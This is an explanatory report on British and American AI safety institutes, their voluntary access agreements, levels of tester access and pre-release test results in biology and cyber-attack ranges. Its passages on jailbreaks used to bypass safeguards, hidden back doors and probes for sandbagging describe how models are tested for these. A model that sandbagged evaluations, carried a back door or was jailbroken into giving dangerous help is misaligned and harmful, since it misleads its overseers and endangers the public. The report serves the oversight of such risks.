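# AI Safety Institutes and the Government Testing of Frontier AI Models under Voluntary Access

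## What is an AI safety institute, and what is voluntary access?

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI systems. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments have since set up their own. The institutes examine frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, and report their findings to ministers, to the developers and sometimes to the public. Most of them cannot approve a product, block it or fine its maker. The British institute is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart, a centre in the Commerce Department, has had three names in three years, and this report uses the abbreviation of the second, CAISI, throughout.

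A general-purpose model is a single trained system that can write software, explain a chemistry paper and draft a letter. It acquires these abilities by training on very large quantities of text and other data, not by having each one programmed in. The developer finds out what the model can do mostly by trying it, because there is no calculation for a frontier model comparable to the one that tells an engineer what load a bridge will bear before it is built. A new model may therefore be good at something its developer never meant to teach it, such as breaking into computer networks.

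Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before its public release. It attracts interest because release makes any dangerous ability available to every user at once. If the developer also publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall the copies. Before 2023, governments had little independent knowledge of models' capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, because the companies held the models, designed the tests and decided which results to publish.

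An outsider needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release. Voluntary access is access that the developer grants by agreement and may limit or refuse without breaking a law. It is still voluntary if the company feels considerable pressure to agree, whether from its own public promises or from the prospect of legislation. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, for example, cover joint research and testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

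Governments can test some models without such an agreement. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. CAISI's assessment of that model appears on the centre's official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Testers need the developer to give them access to models it keeps on its own computers, and to any model in the weeks before its release.

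### From a taskforce to two institutes

In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June and began recruiting AI researchers into government. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, explained the government's reasoning in a speech on 26 October 2023. He argued that only the companies making AI were testing its safety, and that the public should not have to rely on companies to assess their own work. But he declined to rush into regulation, because he doubted that a state could write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand.

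There were also practical reasons for this order of events. A minister can set up a team inside an existing department within months. A regulator normally needs a statute that defines what it covers and what counts as a failure, and nobody had yet agreed on how to measure the dangers. Because the new bodies were set up by the quicker route, they started with no legal right to demand access.

They had promises instead. Sunak's government held an international summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. On the second day, a smaller group without China agreed that governments should have a part in testing new frontier models before and after release, especially for dangers to national security and public safety. The group included the British and American governments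 and developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Their statement set no penalty for companies that failed to cooperate. At the same summit, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which ministers still present as the first of its kind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer of 19 March, Lloyd (2026) called it the world's first state-backed organisation for the scientific study of advanced AI's capabilities and risks.

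The American government announced its own AI Safety Institute during the summit. The Commerce Department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory that does not regulate. Two days before the announcement, President Biden had signed an executive order with one compulsory element, which required developers of the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests to the government. This requirement did not give the new institute the right to run tests itself. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

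At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a longer set of promises. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards each one requires, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below its own limits. The companies promised rather little about government testing. They agreed to consider outside evaluations, including those by their home governments, "as appropriate", and to explain how, if at all, outsiders took part in assessing risk. The Seoul commitments mostly covered what companies would do themselves, so the Bletchley statement remained the more direct promise of government access.

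### Tester, adviser, standard-setter, regulator

An AI safety institute could be a tester, an adviser, a standard-setter or a regulator, and car safety shows how these roles differ. A tester drives the car into a wall and measures what happens to the dummy. An adviser tells the manufacturer that the fuel tank is too far back, but the manufacturer can choose not to move it. A standard-setter specifies the crash speed and the maximum force on the dummy's chest, so that two laboratories can compare their results. A regulator can keep the car off the road, and public debate often treats the institutes as if they had this licensing power.

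One agency may do several of these jobs. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) draws a contrast with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. That agency can also buy its test cars from a dealer, whereas an AI safety institute has to ask for access to an unreleased model.

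AISI tests AI models and gives advice. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, said that it exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and that it researches those risks and ways to reduce them. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, said in a March 2026 answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the institute works with leading developers to measure what their models can do and to recommend mitigations, and that its tests have identified a large number of vulnerabilities. A developer that disagrees with AISI's recommendations can still release the model.

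On its official page, NIST also gives CAISI the tasks of leading unclassified evaluations, making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and working with NIST staff to help industry write voluntary standards. Under the centre's newest name, NIST has published key practices for dealing with incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. None of this binds developers, but the centre's findings may carry more weight than its legal powers suggest, because CAISI has a role in the Trump administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

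The comparison with cars fails in one respect that matters for both institutes, because engineers settled long ago how to crash-test a car. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press in November 2026 that there is still no standard process for testing how safely these agents, which carry out many steps on their own, act. An AI safety institute therefore has to invent much of the test while running it, and a developer who dislikes a result can reasonably dispute the method.

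### What the changes of name changed

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that AISI would become the AI Security Institute, keeping its initials. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said at the time that the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed what "safety" might have covered, but the institute continued to test frontier models, which had been the core of the work since the taskforce. It did not drop the more speculative risks either. Narayan's answer of March 2026 responded to a question about AI systems that might evade human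 control.

The United States went further in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained that censorship and regulation had long been presented as national security, and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. The centre was to evaluate and improve commercial systems, and to examine how foreign ones affected American interests.

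Since then, CAISI has been responsible for both testing dangerous capabilities and promoting the American AI industry. According to its official page, its risk evaluations are limited to "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre is also meant to look for back doors in adversaries' systems and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. In a presentation of 27 March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre. Three were the adoption of AI in the American economy, an international environment favourable to American AI, and competition with China. The other two were secure deployment and the protection of American AI from adversaries. CAISI can still test models well under this mandate, but its two responsibilities may conflict when an American company's model does badly.

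The centre got its third name in the autumn of 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and, probably as a result, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, by 12 October. The phrase may mislead readers who know the field, because researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses human beings in every kind of thinking. Today's models are not at that level, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* points out. The centre still examines the same kind of model as before. Its earlier mission sentence, preserved on a partner page, Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, matches the present one except that the centre's name has changed and "SI" has replaced "AI".

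Changes in the chain of command during 2026 probably matter more than that last change of name. The British institute had belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Under the Burnham government it is to become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the minister Ruth Anderson said in remarks reported by Computer Weekly. CAISI has also been moving closer to the head of government, and its officials now report informally to a White House office, according to former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. It had no permanent head in November, after several changes of leadership.

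### Staff and budgets

In November 2026, the Associated Press put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. US government documents support the CAISI figure to within about $1 million. For fiscal year 2026, Congress provided up to $10 million for the centre, within at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI research, according to the explanatory statement to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the centre's existing base at $11 million.

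In that submission the administration asked Congress for a large increase, to $27 million. About $11 million of the new money was for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million was for research and published evaluations. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation of 16 June, gave the request as $28 million. The two figures seem to differ because the higher one measures the increase from the 2026 budget, while the lower one measures it from a base that NIST had already adjusted upwards for inflation. Congress was still working on the 2027 budget at the time of the presentation, and the figure the Associated Press gave in November, a month into the new fiscal year, was still $10 million.

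Staff numbers are harder to compare, because NIST does not list CAISI's employees separately. It had 93 posts for all its work on AI in 2026, and the request would add 34 for the centre, including evaluation scientists, research engineers and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. NIST aimed to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the requested funding increase, and four without it.

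The ratio that the Associated Press gives implies a budget of about $80 million a year for Britain's AISI. On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than the implied annual budget, though the report gives no period for spending it. Even if Congress granted the full American request, CAISI would have about a third of what AISI had before that announcement.

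## What do the access agreements give a government, and what stays with the developer?

The access agreements give the American and British governments a way to test unreleased models, often in versions with weakened safeguards. The developer still decides which version to hand over, when, for how long and with what documents. The texts of the American agreements do not appear to be public, so most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from press releases, system cards (the reports that developers publish with their models) and researchers who have compared them.

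### The American agreements

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. Each is a memorandum of understanding, which records what the two parties intend to do but is not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* states that the institute would receive access to "major new models" before and after their public release. It is unclear who decides whether an update is large enough to count as a major new model. The institute and each developer would also work together on research into how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks.

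The Trump administration kept the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements but renegotiated them. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the earlier partnerships now reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described those partnerships as "ongoing" under updated memoranda. Officials did not say which clauses had changed.

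The May announcement is the fullest official account of what CAISI receives. Developers "frequently" give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements support testing in classified environments, where officials can use secret knowledge about weapons or cyber operations. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. Tests after release are useful because a developer can still change a model's safeguards or connect it to new tools.

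By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased state-of-the-art models. This suggests the centre was using its access regularly. It is hard to conclude more from the figure, because CAISI did not break it down by company or depth of access, and several evaluations may concern the same model.

Within a week the Commerce Department had removed its announcement from its website. Rozen (2026), in the Reuters report *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found an error message at the address on 11 May and later a redirect to CAISI's own site. The department and the White House did not immediately respond to her questions, and she reported no change to the agreements themselves. The White House had declined to disclose the framework for the separate 30-day review under the executive order of June 2026, according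 to the *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026), filed on 1 September in a lawsuit that her organisation, Protect Democracy, brought to obtain the text.

There is little public information about CAISI's testing standards either. Devin Lynch, a former cyber policy director at the White House, argued in a post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that the centre "will need to define, and publish, what it's testing for". The exact questions probably have to stay secret, because a developer could train a model to answer them, but that reason does not apply to the list of dangers or the level of performance that would cause concern.

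### The British memoranda

Britain has published more of its agreements. The UK government released the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* on 14 February 2025, the day it announced AISI's new name. In it, Anthropic and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describe a "shared intention" to work together on the opportunities of advanced AI.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), published on 11 December, includes both opportunities and security in its title. MLex's *Google DeepMind, UK govt sign agreement on AI opportunities and security* (2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, signed the memorandum for 36 months. Computer Weekly's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to deliver AI* notes that it is not legally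 binding.

On the same day, Google DeepMind announced another memorandum, this time with AISI itself. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) described its subject as foundational research on security and safety. Fortune (2025) listed three topics: monitoring the reasoning steps a model writes out before its answer, the social and emotional effects of AI systems on people, and AI's effects on employment. Joint research is different from testing a model before release, but Fortune also reported that AISI was already testing Google DeepMind's models.

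These broad memoranda are a poor guide to what AISI receives before a particular model's release, and completed tests are better evidence. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. This total is not comparable with CAISI's, which counted evaluations rather than models.

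### The terms of a test

Because access is voluntary, a developer's refusal mainly limits what the institute can find out, and the limits depend on which term the developer refuses.

The developer chooses which checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, the institute tests. Outside testers usually work on a checkpoint from before release, and the developer may keep training the model while they test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a model can change so much in a month that the test no longer describes the product. If the developer will not supply a later version, the institute can report what it found in the earlier one but cannot be sure that the result still holds. An institute that receives no checkpoint has to wait for the released product. The product's filters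 may hide what the model can do, and query limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics.

The developer also sets the release date, so it effectively decides how early testing starts. NIST's announcements provide for access before release but give no minimum period. If the institute receives the model only a few days before launch, it may find a serious flaw that the company has no time to fix by then. The company can then postpone the launch, restrict the product or go ahead.

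An institute that receives a model early may have only a few days to test it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Charnock and colleagues use as their benchmark, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With one to three weeks, testers can try familiar prompts and run existing tests, but they usually cannot design new tests, adapt their tools to the model or repeat a test that went wrong. If the developer refuses an extension, the institute has to report less certain results and may miss an ability that takes skill to draw out.

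Another term is whether the tested model has its safeguards, the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop it from giving dangerous help. If a tester asks for help with a weapon and the model refuses, the tester learns something about the safeguards but almost nothing about the model's knowledge. Testers therefore want a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse, but the developer decides whether to supply it. Without that version, the institute can still measure how well the product resists misuse, but it cannot determine how much danger would remain if somebody got past the safeguards.

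Testing the safeguards requires still more access. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, which are separate programs that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content. Charnock and colleagues report that the companies also shared details of the safeguards' design, their known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores. The testers could therefore see how close a failed attack had come to succeeding, which an ordinary user could not. NIST (2025) stated that both companies had made concrete security improvements as a result of CAISI's work with AISI. The evidence for this comes from the companies' own blog posts.

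Documents from the developer help testers decide where to look. Without them, an institute may spend a short test repeating work the company has already done, or overlook a weakness the company knows about. A developer can disclose which subjects it removed from the training data, what standing instructions the model receives, what its own tests found and how the safeguards work. Disclosures can also be much less detailed. OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but METR could not use it to check the company's methods. Developers seem most protective of their training data. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outsiders more than a general description of its contents.

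The public record is least clear about who may publish the results. NIST's May 2026 announcement gives no rule, and the memoranda that might contain one are secret. The companies described the 2025 security improvements on their own websites, and NIST directed its readers there. Outside testing often involves non-disclosure agreements, and there are good reasons to withhold some material, such as the details of a pathogen or of a working attack on a filter. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI has a contractual right to publish over a developer's objection. Officials may still learn of unpublished results, because one stated purpose of the agreements is to give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do.

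The institute does the testing and brings expertise that companies often lack, which is one reason for a developer to agree. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in May 2026 that companies could not carry out tests related to national security on their own, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A company can also use the findings to improve its product and reassure customers. Companies have another practical reason to cooperate with CAISI, because it is industry's main point of contact in government for this work.

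### Three levels of access

Companies and testers have had no shared terms for how much access a tester gets. The EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access but does not define it in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues therefore proposed three levels in January 2026, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to the model, information about it and time. They intended the levels for outside evaluations in general, but the levels also help describe what a government institute receives.

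At AL1, or black-box access, the tester can only send prompts to the model and read its output. At AL2, or grey-box access, the tester can also see some of the numbers behind the output and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. At AL3, or white-box access, the tester can examine and alter the model's internal workings. These include its activations, which are the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a prompt, and its gradients, which measure how a small change inside the model would affect its output.

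| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts, answers and written reasoning; several checkpoints; a helpful-only version; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the tester's data; control over how the model selects words; probabilities of words; classifier responses | Full activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards a goal the tester defines; full access to classifiers |
| Information | Subjects included in and excluded from training; standing instructions; safeguards and their performance; the company's statements about its own tests | Settings and tool configurations; a detailed description of the company's test methods | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; thresholds at which filters act |
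| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large increase in capability | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Actual tests do not fit neatly into one level. AISI's few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 were well short of the time AL1 requires, yet both institutes have received classifier scores, which belong to AL2. Charnock and colleagues believe AL2 is "clearly within reach" for developers. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box access on a closed model, whose weights the company does not release. But they relied on public information, and the institutes may have had deeper access under their unpublished agreements.

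More of one kind of access does not always make up for a lack of another. A back door, a hidden instruction that changes the model's behaviour when a certain trigger appears, is very hard to find with prompts alone, even if the tester has the full training data. A tester with only a week will probably not get through a thousand pages of internal reports.

### The same question at each level

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model could help an attacker take over a company's network. The testers build a simulated network, called a cyber range, in which one particular command lets an attacker reach the main server.

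At AL1 the testers use the helpful-only version and switch off the filters, so refusals are unlikely to explain a failure. They run the model 200 times, and it never finds the command. If the attempts are independent, the testers can be 95% confident that the model's success rate in this set-up is below about 1.5%, because a model with a higher rate would very probably have succeeded at least once. This is reassuring if an attacker makes only a few attempts, but less so if the attacker can automate thousands or has better prompts and tools than the testers. The institute can report that it did not find the ability with its methods, but it can't conclude that the model lacks it.

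At AL2 the testers can also see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next piece of text as it writes. They run the winning command through the model, multiply the probabilities of its successive pieces, and find that the model had a 0.04% (1 in 2,500) chance of writing it. At that rate, 200 attempts would all fail about 92% of the time, so the result at AL1 was to be expected. An attacker who made 10,000 attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The true risk could be higher, because other commands might also work.

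The testers then fine-tune the model on examples of network attacks, and its success rate rises to 30%. They can now conclude that an attacker who could retrain the model could get substantial help from it. They cannot tell exactly how much of this ability the model already had and how much their examples added. The result therefore matters most if customers will be able to fine-tune the model, or if somebody might steal it.

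AL3 helps testers check whether the model recognised the test and deliberately performed badly, which researchers call sandbagging. They can train a probe, a small program that looks for a pattern in the model's activations, to detect signs of this. If the model starts finding the command when they suppress the pattern, they have strong evidence that the earlier failures were misleading. If the probe finds nothing, and other changes to the model's internal state do not help it succeed, they have better reason to think the model cannot do the task. They can also read the company's internal transcripts to see whether its own staff got better results.

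Even at AL3, the institute could not prove that the model lacks the ability, because a probe can miss the relevant pattern. Also, most evidence that white-box methods uncover hidden abilities comes from models with public weights. But the institute could still give a minister a much more useful answer than at AL1, because it would have tested several explanations for the failure.

### Why a developer may refuse deeper access

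The access that makes a test more informative can also make it easier to steal or damage a model. Hurel and colleagues developed a matrix that rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of security failure, working with evaluators, developers and security specialists in three workshops between October and December 2025. A "high" rating means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access clearly helps, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table gives five of the risks they rated, with a dash where they saw no applicable risk.

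| What the tester can reach | Theft of the model | Reconstruction of its capabilities | Tampering | Bypass of safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Model internals, to read | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Model internals, to change | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Settings and standing instructions | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
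| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Tools and outside connections | – | – | – | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

Permission to change the model's internals carries the highest overall risk. Somebody with this access could remove the safeguards or insert a back door, and unlike a clever prompt, the change would affect every later user of that copy. Permission to read the internals creates a risk of theft, because anyone who copies the weights has the model itself. Even ordinary prompts carry some risk, because a competitor can send very large numbers of them and train its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation.

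Any customer will be able to send prompts once the model is on sale, so the institute's tests add little to the risk of someone bypassing safeguards that way. The high rating for this risk is therefore a weaker argument against government testing than it may appear. This reasoning does not apply to weights and training data, which the developer does not intend to give to anybody.

Two further risks in the matrix apply to nearly all types of access. An intruder may steal a tester's password or digital key, or an account may remain active after the test has ended. In August 2025 Google's security researchers reported that attackers had stolen access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records. The attackers used the tokens to extract large amounts of data. The theft shows how an attacker can get in through a trusted outsider, although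 it did not involve model testing. In a closer parallel, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the complete weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

Some of the risks come from the test itself. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only version to plan a real attack. Testers who work with several companies may also unintentionally carry one company's ideas to another. This could concern developers that work with CAISI, which has agreements with five competitors. Testing also takes up the time of the company's engineers, who have to prepare special versions, supervise access and answer questions in the weeks before a launch, when they are likely to be busiest.

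The matrix is a limited guide to government testing. Hurel and colleagues studied only evaluation companies and independent researchers, and excluded regulators and law enforcement. They call their ratings indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, which has an interest in the terms of outside access, supported the project. A government institute may have better-vetted staff and more secure buildings than a small evaluation company. It may also be a more attractive target for a foreign intelligence service, since it holds information about several companies' models.

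The two papers define the access levels slightly differently. Hurel and colleagues adopt the names AL1 to AL3 but place the model's raw reasoning and standing instructions at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues include both at AL1. An institute and a developer that agreed on "AL1 access" could therefore disagree about what the developer had promised.

Many of the security problems have partial solutions. A company can let testers examine a model's internals through a controlled interface, so the weights never leave its servers, or invite them to work on its premises. Accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record what each tester did. Hurel and colleagues assign the technical controls to the developer, and the contracts and most of the procedures to the developer and the tester jointly. A developer with few security staff may reasonably find it easier to refuse access than to set all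 this up during a product launch. A legal power to demand access would not remove that work or the risk of theft.

An institute has difficulty telling a real security concern from a wish to avoid an embarrassing result, because the company knows much more about its own systems. The matrix helps the institute ask which risk the company has in mind and which control would reduce it. For example, if a company refuses fine-tuning because it fears tampering, the institute can propose that the testers work on an isolated copy, which the company deletes afterwards.

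## How is a model tested before release, and what have the tests shown?

After a developer hands over a model, the institute's staff choose a danger to examine and build tasks that stand in for it. They then look for ways to get the model's best performance, run it many times, score the attempts and report the results. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explained this process in 2024. At the time, the institute thought the science wasn't developed enough for an evaluation to certify a system as safe.

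### From a danger to a result

Testers start with a possible harm and work out which abilities it would require, a process AISI calls risk modelling. For example, an amateur planning a chemical attack can already search the internet, so a model adds to the danger only if it helps with something a search does not, perhaps working out why a procedure keeps failing. Testers should therefore measure troubleshooting more than textbook knowledge. In 2024 AISI prioritised chemical and biological misuse, cyber-attacks, systems that act with little human oversight, effects on people and society, and safeguards. It also hoped to define capability thresholds and to decide before each test which results would count as crossing them.

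Testing for the real harm would be dangerous, so testers need a harmless substitute. For the amateur chemist, this could be an ordinary laboratory procedure that goes wrong in similar ways. Specialists have to check the substitute, because a model might do well on it and still be useless to an attacker, or do badly on it and still be useful. AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between models and inexperienced users, because an expert's question may already contain part of the answer.

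The quickest tests are sets of questions that software can give to a model and grade within days. Agent tests give the model tools and a multi-step task. Many of AISI's cyber tests are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden string of characters, the flag, in a computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model, but they usually try each scenario only once. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. These studies come closest to measuring the danger, but they take too long to run for every subject, so testers mainly use them to establish which scores on the quicker tests should cause concern. Testers also need baselines, which are the scores of people or earlier models on the same tasks.

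Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do. Testers rewrite the prompts, change the settings, fine-tune the model and bypass its safeguards. They also build scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools, keep files and try again after a mistake. They set a limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a higher limit lets the model work for longer. Testers can inflate a score if they adjust their prompts until the model passes the same tasks they are going to report, so AISI keeps one set of tasks for practice and another for the test.

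A model can respond differently each time, so testers repeat the tasks as often as the schedule allows. In 2024 AISI was trying out three tiers of testing. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying result led to another one or two weeks with more manual work, and a large jump in capability led to several weeks with red teams and perhaps an uplift study. By that timetable, the few days AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 were enough only for the lightest tier. AISI acknowledged that if the quick tests miss a dangerous ability, testers won't go on to the slower ones.

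To save time, AISI designs its experiments and drafts the report before the model arrives. Its staff write down the tasks, the scoring rules and the kinds of claim they expect to make, leaving only the final prompts and settings open. This also makes it harder to choose a flattering or alarming measure after seeing the results.

Scoring is easy when a task has a flag, because the model either found the right characters or didn't. For a long answer about biology, a specialist has to write a marking guide, and a person or another language model has to apply it. AISI checks its automatic markers against human experts' scores. Testers can also give partial credit, for example by counting how many stages of an attack the model completed. If they recorded only complete successes, scores might stay at zero for years and then rise suddenly.

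AISI tries to report to the developer before launch, when the company can still change the safeguards. Inside the institute, only named groups see the material, and staff use code names for the companies and exercises. AISI also wants developers to guarantee that they will not log the tests, so that the questions stay secret.

### The joint tests of 2024

The American and British institutes, then called US AISI and UK AISI, first tested an unreleased model together in the autumn of 2024. Anthropic released the model, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 22 October. The institutes published their results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on 19 November, four weeks after the public began using the model.

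The joint testing by the US and UK institutes was a fairly loose arrangement. They ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), and only the US institute published results on biology. Together, the tests covered biology, cyber-attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes were open about their methods. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) includes the instructions for the language model that marked answers in the American safeguard tests, so other researchers could judge whether the marking was sensible. METR also assessed the model, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*.

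In December the institutes published a second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* again came out after the model's release, on 5 December. The accompanying technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers the same subjects as before, except safeguards. The institutes and OpenAI both said the tests were on "a version" of o1, so it is unclear how closely the results apply to the released product. OpenAI's system card mentions the tests but not the findings.

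The two institutes still work together in this way. In July 2026, AISI announced a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a model that was behind the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

### Biology, chemistry and safeguards

In the 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the testers gave the model bioinformatics tools, the programs that biologists use to analyse genetic data. With these tools, it could match human experts on some biology research questions, according to *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. The group used the finding to argue for the institute's importance. The test also illustrates elicitation, because testers who had only asked the model questions would probably have underestimated it.

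The danger such a score represents is harder to judge, because an attacker also has to obtain materials and succeed in the laboratory. A model that answers research questions well may still leave an amateur far from able to make a weapon. Uplift studies can reduce this uncertainty, but they can only use tasks that are harmless in themselves. Public results on biology and chemistry are also less detailed than those on cyber-attacks, probably partly because, as AISI noted, a thorough risk model often depends on highly sensitive information about weapons and the people who want them.

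To test safeguards, testers try to get past the product's own refusals and filters using jailbreaks, which are prompts or other tricks that get a model to answer a request it should refuse. The Center for AI Policy considered the 2024 results on safeguards a significant shortcoming.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in the company's own, more recent tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would get through at least once about 59% of the time. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol gives over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, because a trick that has worked once will probably work again. The company may also notice an account that keeps trying and restrict it.

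### Cyber tests, from short puzzles to whole networks

AISI's most detailed published results are on cyber-attacks. It started in 2023 by questioning chatbots, moved on to capture-the-flag challenges and then built cyber ranges. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. No model had completed any of these before April 2025.

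A capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill at a time, whereas an attack on a company may take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with 32 steps between the first reconnaissance and full control, to test this kind of attack. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

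Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint had completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems of "Cooling Tower", not in its operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. A government that tested models only at launch could have missed the difference between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints.

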